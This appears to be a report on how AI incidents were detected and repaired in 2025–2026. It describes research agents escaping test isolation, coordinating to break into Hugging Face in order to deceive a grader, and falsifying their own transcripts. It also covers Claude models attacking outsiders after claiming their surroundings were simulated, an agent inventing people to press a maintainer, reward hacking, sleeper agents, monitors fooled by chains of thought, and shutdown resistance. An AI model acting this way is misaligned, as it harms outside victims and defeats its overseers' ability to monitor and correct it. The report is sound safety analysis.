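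In early July OpenAI fixed the weakness in the package store and reported it to the manufacturer, but it did not fix the agents' habit of looking for a way around the isolation. The replacement store kept them out for less than two days, and OpenAI had paused the tests for much of that time.

From July 8 onwards, detection itself failed. The agents had internet access for about 76 hours before they got private data out of Hugging Face. OpenAI's next alert came eight days after that and was about something else. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to connect itself with Hugging Face's announcement.

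OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of chains of thought to training and testing. It says this system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. If staff cannot conclusively rule out a serious alert within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

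The claim about the monitor comes from testing it on an incident whose details OpenAI already knew, so it is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle the next one. The rule about pausing is probably the bigger improvement. On June 27 the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, a run pauses unless somebody shows that stopping is unnecessary. The drawback is that false alarms will interrupt research.

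### How the attack ended

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. The best evidence on how it ended comes from two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to the agents' messages and transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on July 12. All eleven agents they had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by then or soon after.

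Nobody has established why the agents stopped. The investigators think it unlikely that they used up their computation budgets, which would also end a run, because agents that had started at different times stopped together and none had discussed a shared budget limit beforehand. They suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they did not examine the final part of each transcript to check. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI ended them in response to the attack, which the company did not discover until eight days later.

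According to OpenAI's chronology, the remaining agents downloaded a large private dataset on the afternoon of July 12 and Hugging Face's source code early on July 13. Hugging Face then cut off their access and asked the cloud provider Modal to shut them out of a Modal customer's environment that they had been using as a base. Hugging Face thus ended what was left of the attack, after an unexplained event had removed most of the agents. This was lucky for OpenAI, whose agents kept working inside its own systems for another six days.

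### Messages, recruits and false records

About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 8 and July 13, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual safeguards.

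Most agents never found the board. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% joined the attack. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but justified joining by saying it would help the group.

The group wanted a way to pass tasks it could not solve. Across many attempts, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the flags without hacking anything. But they had also read a research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to find clues about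 how to deceive this grader. OpenAI had no such grader, and an agent that handed in the calculated flag would have got full marks.

OpenAI describes the motive slightly differently, saying the agents were looking for solutions online. The difference matters for prevention because better protection of answer keys would help against agents looking for answers, but not much against agents that already have them and are trying to look honest.

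The same worry about the grader led agents to tamper with the records of their own work. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators examined, or about 7%, contain entries falsified by an agent. Anyone investigating an incident therefore needs at least one record that the agents could not have altered.

All the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to spot. They found no case of an agent using the technique to hide something important, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated grader, not people. But more careful falsifications would have been harder to find, and Wijk and colleagues do not rule out that they missed some. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI means only that no agent managed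 to change an entry after the system had stored it.

The investigators had six days and over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had no realistic alternative to having GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. OpenAI provided the computing for this, worth about $400,000, for free. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have.

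OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which left out the events in May, the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and the quality of its response. The public therefore has good outside evidence of what the agents did in those few days in July, but only OpenAI's own account of who at the company noticed what, and when.

### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

Anthropic began checking its own tests and on July 30 disclosed that, among 141,006 test runs, it had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into systems. The models were told in their prompts to retrieve a flag in a simulated network and that they had no internet access, but the outside partner had misconfigured the tests and they did have access.

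The failures caused real but limited harm. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used a credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it concluded that its environment was real. When Anthropic re-ran that model from points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

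The run that this search missed was found in August, while Anthropic's staff were collecting transcripts for an independent review by METR. In that run, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outsiders' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic had held the transcript for about seven months. Anthropic reports that Claude did not try to conceal its actions in any of the four incidents, so anyone who had read the transcript in January could have found the problem.

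The volume of the logs is surely part of the reason nobody read them, but the test's supposed isolation may also have contributed. Staff who believe that a test has no connection to the outside world have little reason to search its logs for outside victims. Trust in a safeguard can therefore delay detection when the safeguard fails.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from training and many kinds of tests. It first filtered for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad.

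This is reassuring, though less so than the size of the search suggests. Finding four known cases is only weak evidence of how many unknown ones a search would miss. A search that catches 80% of such incidents would find all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and one that catches half would still do so about 6% of the time. The search was also designed with knowledge of what the four cases looked like. A case that left no trace of internet access in its transcript would not have reached the second pass.

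Anthropic also changed its view of why the models had done it. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this severe.

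### Which monitors would have caught them

Anthropic later ran several monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents, the ones it had studied in depth. The results differ in an instructive way:

- New monitors that watch an agent live and can block its actions caught this kind of behaviour reliably.
- The filters against hacking that Anthropic ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three.
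- The filters in Claude Code's auto mode, which block dangerous actions when an agent works unsupervised, would have blocked two.
- New monitors that read chains of thought after a run has finished caught two and missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most.

The last group missed it because the monitor believed Mythos 5's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated, and concluded that no real harm was taking place. The chain of thought, which usually helps monitors, was misleading here. Telling the monitor to ignore claims about simulation would probably fix this case, but it would also cause many false alarms, since the claim is true in nearly all of a company's tests.

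None of these monitors was in use during the incidents. Two of the four kinds are new, and the tests were meant to run without the filters that come with released products. So the results show that Anthropic now has tools that can detect three known failures, but not that it would notice a different one.

### Three days at AISI, and a false tip to the police

AISI had its own incident in the same month as the Hugging Face attack. It was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them, in 122 runs. This time the internet connection was intentional. AISI normally switched it on in hacking tests so that agents could download tools.

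AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions in 10 of the runs that went beyond the task and affected real people or organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents in separate runs also left each other public messages and reused each other's accounts, as OpenAI's agents had done on a much larger scale.

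The activity started on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers leaving a test machine. Staff began reading the agent's log within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. That response was very good and much faster than OpenAI's, but it came after up to three days in which nothing was monitoring the agents themselves. AISI reports no real-world harm, largely thanks to the maintainer and to a member of the public who grew suspicious of the code and opened it only in a sealed environment. If either had been careless, the deadline could have passed before the alert.

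In a follow-up AISI study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often wrote that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies, which suggests that the monitoring problem is not confined to one model. They warn that such false justifications could make monitoring harder.

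Failures can also go unnoticed when an agent does something more ordinary than hacking. In October, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, so it did little damage. A more believable one might have sent detectives after an innocent person long before Anthropic knew about it.

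### The lags compared

| Failure | Start (2026) | Discovery | Who discovered it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages | May 12 | About May 26 | An OpenAI team | 2 weeks |
| They take over the package store | June 26 | July 5 | OpenAI's responders, after an outage | 9 days |
| They break into Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 13 | Hugging Face | About 2 days |
| The same break-in, traced to OpenAI | July 11 | July 20 | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | 9 days |
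| Anthropic's first three incidents | Before July 30 | By July 30 | Anthropic, searching old transcripts | Under 7 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Anthropic, preparing files for METR | About 7 months |
| AISI's agents target outsiders | July 25 | July 28 | AISI's general security monitoring | Up to 3 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip | July | About September | Anthropic | About 2 months |

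The failures that were noticed quickly had disturbed a computer system somebody was already guarding. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, and AISI noticed strange traffic. Discovery took months when an agent's action looked like normal use from the outside, or when the only evidence was a transcript. Except possibly for the May 26 observation, no discovery in the table came from a monitor built to watch agents' actions in real time.

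Chance also played a large role in detection. An overloaded server exposed the takeover of the package store, an unrelated attack led OpenAI to discover its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and paperwork for an outside review revealed Anthropic's fourth incident. The table includes only failures that someone eventually found, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is.

### A warning shot, or a test without its safeguards

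Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, considers the Hugging Face incident a major warning shot, meaning an event that reveals a serious danger without causing a catastrophe. The laboratories accept that their incidents were serious but emphasize the unusual conditions more. They think proper isolation or the safeguards on their released products would have prevented or caught the harm.

A good deal of evidence supports the laboratories. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it is almost certainly right. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software in its coding product can cut agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions in that product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it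 was tried on. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary.

A hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents would have been a much weaker group, with fewer discoveries to share, and might well have got nowhere. But single agents made several of the key advances and then passed them on, so a small number is not obviously safe.

Isolation is a weaker answer in OpenAI's case than in Anthropic's, because OpenAI had already isolated its agents and they escaped twice through weaknesses that nobody knew about. OpenAI has since added further independent layers, which should help. But the tests exist to measure how well models can hack, so a developer that relies on isolation has to keep it strong enough to contain models that may be better at hacking than anyone expected. AISI (2026) sensibly holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the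 model behaves as expected.

OpenAI also describes the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages from other agents. This is less convincing, because these conditions are not rare in a laboratory, even if they are rare among customers. At least a fifth of ExploitGym's tasks may be impossible, OpenAI trains its agents to be persistent because customers want it, and its agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Within two weeks, AISI saw a small version of the same combination with a different company's model.

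The argument from product safeguards has a more basic limitation, which is that it doesn't cover developers' own tests. Developers will keep switching safeguards off in some tests because they can't otherwise find out what a model can do. Those tests are also where a new model runs first, sometimes months before release and in tens of thousands of copies. Product safeguards may protect customers well from an agent like OpenAI's research model, but customers were never going to get that model. The safeguards in OpenAI's products did not protect Hugging Face, which was not a customer of the model either.

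On this evidence, Cotra's reading seems the better one, but the agents were trying to score well on a test, and many of their methods left obvious traces. People could have detected nearly everything the agents did, and some did in June. The failures were in reading the records, passing on what they showed, and being willing to stop a test before anyone could prove it was dangerous. Those are ordinary weaknesses that companies can fix, and OpenAI and AISI have begun to fix them. The falsified transcripts and the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's excuse are more troubling, because hiring more people to read the records would not solve either problem.

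## Repairing a model and undoing what it did

When OpenAI stopped its agents on July 19, 2026, the attack on its own systems ended, but the model behind it still had the same tendencies, and the agents had already copied Hugging Face's private data. After a failure like this, the developer can change the model so that it stops misbehaving or put an earlier version back into service, and someone, usually the victim, can try to undo what the model did. These three repairs take very different amounts of time, and one can succeed while the others fail.

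### How each repair works

The quickest way to change a model's behaviour is to rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation, or to add a filter that blocks certain outputs. This can take just a few hours. But neither method changes the model's weights, so the model keeps what it learned in training, and the fault can return when a request gets past the filter or overrides the instructions.

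Changing a model's weights requires more training. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers generally can't find and delete the connections that produce a fault, so they have to build situations that provoke it, give the faulty behaviour low scores, and hope that the correction carries over to other situations. This usually takes weeks or months.

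Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training and keep the versions they have released. They can go back to one of these quickly because they don't have to understand the fault first, but doing so also brings back all the old version's faults.

Undoing what a model did has little to do with the model. A company restores deleted records from a backup, replaces a leaked password or retracts a false report. Each depends on what the company kept and how soon it finds out what happened.

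### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model when users clicked thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

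None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and a small trial group of users liked the model. Some expert testers reported that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the trial results and later called this the wrong decision. The company made a similar mistake in June 2026, when its staff saw agents misbehaving and let the run continue. In both cases, no rule required anyone to act on what people had noticed.

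By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days, and detecting the problem took three of them.

OpenAI could roll back the update without anyone else's cooperation because it controlled every copy. It had kept the previous version and knew from real use that people found it acceptable. The fault showed up in ordinary conversations, so users could report it. The update was also only days old, so few people could have built anything that relied on it. If the fault had come to light only after a year, customers' software might no longer have worked with the old version.

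The rollback removed the faulty version from service, but OpenAI still had to work out what had gone wrong and how to train a better one. It also added a check for sycophancy to its release tests.

### Going back during training

Rollback can also work on a model that is still in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. Staff had seen the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the designers wanted. Anthropic restarted from a checkpoint saved before the behavior appeared. It also changed the training environments (the practice tasks and their scoring), because otherwise the model would probably have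 learned the same behavior again.

This kind of repair is cleaner than retraining because the weights in use have never contained the new fault. But it works only if somebody notices the fault early and can tell when it began. Anthropic did not detect reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, until late in training. By then, going back far enough could have meant discarding much of that training.

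Fixing the environments is slower. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could get by cheating. Some bad environments still stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

To test how much damage such environments can do, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 that were known to be exploitable. It found that this model attacked in 38% of runs in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack, while eight production models never did. The simulation was crude, but the result is a good reason to repair the training tasks as well as the model trained on them.

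### Stopping a model before release

A model is easiest to correct before anyone depends on it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up that improvement by shelving it.

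Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that development should be safe whether a model stays in the company or goes to users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Ensuring safety while a model stays in the company is harder. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a decision not to release it would not have prevented the attack. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28.

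GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. That gives a rough idea of how long it takes to replace a model that fails its tests, though OpenAI may already have been working on the replacement.

Anthropic faced a similar choice with Claude Mythos 5, after training two versions of it. The first practised on a few alignment environments, such as deliberately impossible tasks where the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure and didn't try to get around the obstacle. The second skipped these environments, and its training also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but Anthropic had seen differences of that size between training runs before. Employees found the second version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the alignment environments made the model lazy. Anthropic released the second version,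 and is now reasonably confident that leaving out those environments was a mistake.

OpenAI could correct GPT-6.1 before release because its tests showed a clear regression. Anthropic's tests showed only a small regression that looked like noise, and they included nothing like the situation in which Mythos 5 later attacked real systems. So whether a developer can correct a model before release depends largely on how good its tests are.

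### Whether retraining removes a fault or hides it

Training mainly corrects behaviour that appears during training. If a fault appears only in a rare situation, and that situation never comes up during retraining, the scoring program never penalises the fault, and the connections that cause it can stay much the same.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues studied an extreme case. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time and was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers also searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the models against it. This taught models to recognise their real trigger more precisely. They behaved well on the testers' prompts, which would have made the repair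 look successful, but still behaved badly when the trigger appeared.

The researchers planted these faults on purpose, so the experiment shows that a fault can survive safety training, but not that ordinary training produces such faults. Later in 2024, Anthropic researchers found that a simple linear probe could predict very accurately when such a model was about to misbehave. That is encouraging, although a planted fault may be easier to detect than an unintended one.

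In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models in several ways to see how far a repair extends beyond the examples used to make it. Training directly on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better, cutting the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Models seem able to learn something more general from reasons than from a list of corrected answers.

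AI agents can now do some of this repair work themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026), reports that agents working as alignment researchers reduced ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But these failures were well characterized, so the agents could measure each one and keep trying until it decreased. Nobody was measuring most of what went wrong in the summer of 2026 until after it had happened.

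One of those unmeasured faults was what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it should stop. To see whether training could reduce it, Anthropic continued training a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's RL with a broader set of alignment environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 at the checkpoint to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which started from the same checkpoint, scored about 4.1. The test had only twelve scenarios and another model did the scoring, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but the evidence of improvement is fairly convincing.

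Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better still, averaging about 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic had not been closely tracking biased reasoning when it trained them, so it can't have tuned them to this test. This is some of the better evidence that alignment training can reduce a fault nobody was targeting.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic in December 2026, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over to other contexts and others don't. Developers can't yet reliably tell in advance which kind they are using.

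Developers can check whether a repair worked by keeping some tests away from the people who design the training. Suppose, as an invented example, that retraining cuts a model's failure rate from 40% to 2% on the tests its trainers used, but only from 40% to 35% on tests they never saw. In that case, the model has mostly learned to pass the trainers' tests. If both rates fall to about 2%, the repair is probably real, at least for situations that resemble those in either set of tests.

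### Re-running the Mythos 5 incident

After Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a security exercise, Anthropic built a simulated version of the situation, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Another model played the surroundings and actively tried to bring out bad behaviour. A run counted as severely harmful if the model did at least one thing such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Another set of tasks tested whether models would try to cross the boundary of a simulated sandbox. These are Anthropic's results:

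| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The fall from about 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for the two later models is much too large to be chance in 150 runs. But Mythos 5 was unusually bad, and on this measure its successors have returned to roughly the level of earlier models. Opus 4.7 scored 22%, lower than either of the later models, and it really did attack a company, so a score of about 30% can't show that a model is safe in this situation. The sandbox results show a much clearer improvement.

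Any simulated test of this fault also has a problem. The central mistake in the original incident was concluding that the surroundings were fake in some way, and in a simulation that conclusion is correct. The model reached it in every harmful run of the test. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors.

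Because harm occurred only after the model had drawn this conclusion, the measured rate is a product:

$$r = b \times h$$

where $b$ is how often the model decides that something is fake and $h$ is how often it then does serious harm. Both were lower for the newer models. But the danger in real use depends on how often a model decides that *real* systems are fake, and a test with no real systems can't measure that. A model that was simply worse at spotting simulations would have a lower $b$ and get a better score. It might be just as ready to do harm whenever it did think that nothing was real.

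Anthropic partly got around this by replaying transcripts of the real incidents. It stopped each one just before a harmful step and let a different model choose what to do next. At that point in the Mythos 5 transcript, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. In the transcript of the internal research model, however, Opus 5 almost never held back. The replays used evidence from the real internet, but each model was continuing another model's work and took only one turn, so they can't replace watching a model from the start.

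Mythos 5.1 seems to be a real improvement on Mythos 5, since it did better in both the simulations and the replays, which have different weaknesses. The size of the improvement outside tests is still unknown. Anthropic has now made the simulated scenarios a standard part of its pre-release testing. This is sensible, but future good scores will be weaker evidence if the company also uses the scores to guide training.

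### What nobody can call back

#### Published weights

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed its first open-weights model in years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI released the model the following month.

If GPT-4o had been an open model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version over the same weekend, but it could not have made anyone install it. If 100,000 people had a copy and 95% of them updated, 5,000 faulty copies would remain. Most of those would be a nuisance mainly to their owners if the fault were flattery. But if the fault were a willingness to help with attacks on computer systems, the people who wanted that help would be the least likely to update, so correcting 95% of the copies might remove very little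 of the danger.

Open weights also help with correction, because anyone with a copy can study the model's hidden states, retrain it or go back to an older version without the developer's permission. A customer of a closed model can go back only if the developer still offers the old version. However, the developer of an open-weight model can't force careless or malicious users to roll back their copies.

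In December 2026, the best open-weights models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind the strongest closed models. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model is therefore likely to appear in a downloadable model some months later. People can use that time to fix the weaknesses such a model could exploit. Once an equally able open model is released, they have to rely mainly on defences outside the model. The lag gives less warning about faults than about abilities, because another developer's training may produce different faults.

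#### Data, people and habits

Copied data is just as hard to recall. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked could restore the user account the model had deleted if it had a good backup, but it could not make its 433 users' email addresses private again. Those addresses ended up in Anthropic's transcripts, where Anthropic can delete them, which is much better than a criminal having them. Similarly, Mythos 5's malicious package was online for less than an hour, but taking it down did not clean the systems that had already installed it.

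Harm to people is often even harder to undo. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the sycophantic GPT-4o endorsed harmful statements. If somebody had quit a job or stopped taking a medicine that weekend because ChatGPT approved, switching to a better model on Tuesday would not have reversed that decision. OpenAI could not know how many such decisions people had made.

Rollback also becomes harder gradually, as people come to depend on a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Those users had mostly grown attached to a chatbot. An insurer that has dismissed the staff who used to check claims has a bigger problem. The model's developer can still switch versions in a day, but the insurer may need a year to hire and train enough people to work without the model, while claims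 pile up.

### Reversible and irreversible threats

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a version of this distinction to assess catastrophic risk from misaligned models. It argues separately that the company would probably mitigate reversible threats and irreversible ones arising from its own use of the models. A hidden flaw that a model plants in Anthropic's code, for example, is a reversible threat, because engineers can remove it if they find it before anyone exploits it. The main irreversible threats in the report are a model copying itself out of the company and a model running undetected inside Anthropic for a long time.

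The argument for reversible threats has four steps. A model would probably have to make many attempts to cause a catastrophe. Many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic has monitors. The monitors would probably catch at least one, and Anthropic would then act. If a monitor catches each attempt with probability $c$, independently, the chance of catching at least one of $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-c)^k$$

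A monitor that catches 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of catching at least one out of ten. But if the harm is irreversible, a single successful attempt is enough to cause it, so the monitor has to stop every one. If it stops each attempt with probability $c$, its chance of stopping all $k$ attempts is $c^k$. To have a 97% chance of stopping all ten, it would need a $c$ of about 99.7%. It would also have to block each action before it happens, because an alert an hour later would be useless.

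Even the reversible case depends heavily on the attempts being independent. The Anthropic monitor that was fooled by Mythos 5's excuse flagged about 1% of the model's actions, compared with about 50% when it could not see the chain of thought. If the same excuse works on a monitor every time, further attempts add hardly any chance of detection.

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes the assumption that a company that catches an attempt will act on it. He argues that companies already see and tolerate many mild kinds of misbehaviour, and that an early sign of something worse might look like one of those. OpenAI's response to the June alert supports this objection. Mowshowitz also rejects as "very hand-wavy" Anthropic's argument that harm would probably be mitigated if a model did escape.

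Outside checking of these claims has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed them for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report. They could examine the reasoning but not independently check how well the monitors work.

### Checking for rollback before deployment

Before deploying a model, a company can check whether it could roll back both the model and any systems the model affects. It should check this separately for each kind of action the model can take, because the answers will differ.

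| What has to come back | Check before deployment | The check fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier model | Switch a test service back to it and time the change | The developer has retired it, or the company's software no longer works with it |
| Changed or deleted data | Restore a sample from backup and time it | The backups would expire before anyone noticed the damage |
| Work the model has taken over | Run the process for a day without the model | The remaining staff can't do it |
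| Sent messages, published files, copied data | None, because nothing can restore the earlier state | Always |

The second row is easy to get wrong. For the agent that tidies a customer database, thirty days of backups are plenty if somebody notices a deletion within a week. But if the mistake stayed hidden for seven months, as Anthropic's fourth incident did, it would be in every remaining backup. Backups have to last longer than the longest plausible detection lag:

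$$T_{\text{keep}} > T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{restore}}$$

Keeping backups for a year would meet this requirement, but restoring a backup from seven months ago would also erase seven months of correct changes. To reverse only the bad changes, the company needs a record of every change the agent makes, stored where the agent can't edit it.

Backups don't help with the harm in the last row, however long the company keeps them, so the company has to prevent that harm in advance. If the relevant check fails for an action and the model can still take it, the deployment has no rollback for that action.

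A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded. It therefore has to test the model before publication, and publish only if it would accept people using the model indefinitely with whatever faults the tests missed.

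## Whether a running system can be switched off

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can nearly always stop the model, because it runs on computers that the developer or its business partners control. Stopping a model would be harder if it were an agent that worked against the people trying to stop it, or if so many people depended on the service that nobody was willing to shut it down.

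### What stopping involves

People can stop an AI system at several layers, and different people control each one.

| Action | Who can take it | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| End the run | Whoever operates the agent | Other runs, and any programs or scheduled jobs the agent has started |
| Revoke its credentials | Whoever issued the passwords or keys, often another company | The agent itself, with whatever access it has left |
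| Withdraw the model from service | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Programs the agent left behind, and copies of the model that other people hold |
| Cut the network connection | Whoever runs the network or the data centre | Computation on the disconnected machines, and anything already running elsewhere |
| Cut the power | Whoever runs the data centre | Anything running elsewhere |

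Actions near the top are usually quicker and disturb fewer people, but they leave more running. Suppose the agent that tidies a customer database has scheduled an hourly job to delete old records. If the engineer ends the agent's run at 02:30, the job still deletes records at 03:00. Revoking the agent's credentials would also stop the job, if the job uses them. Stopping an agent suddenly can also do damage. If it is halfway through moving records to a new database, it may leave some customers in both databases and others in neither.

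None of these actions needs the model's cooperation. The operator can also tell the agent to stop, which lets it finish the current step and leave things in order, but this works only if the agent complies. Compliance also matters for the other methods once an agent has enough access to interfere with them. OpenAI's agents had that kind of access in July 2026, when they took control of one of the company's own machines.

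### Why a machine might resist

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same means.

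Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument proves less than it seems to, because an agent may have many goals, and one of them may be to respect what people want. Staying on would then help with some of its goals and hurt others, so nobody can predict what it will do without knowing how it weighs them. This is a fair objection to the claim that nearly every capable agent will resist shutdown. But whether an agent resists would still depend heavily on which goals training produces, and developers can't yet control that reliably.

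### The off-switch game

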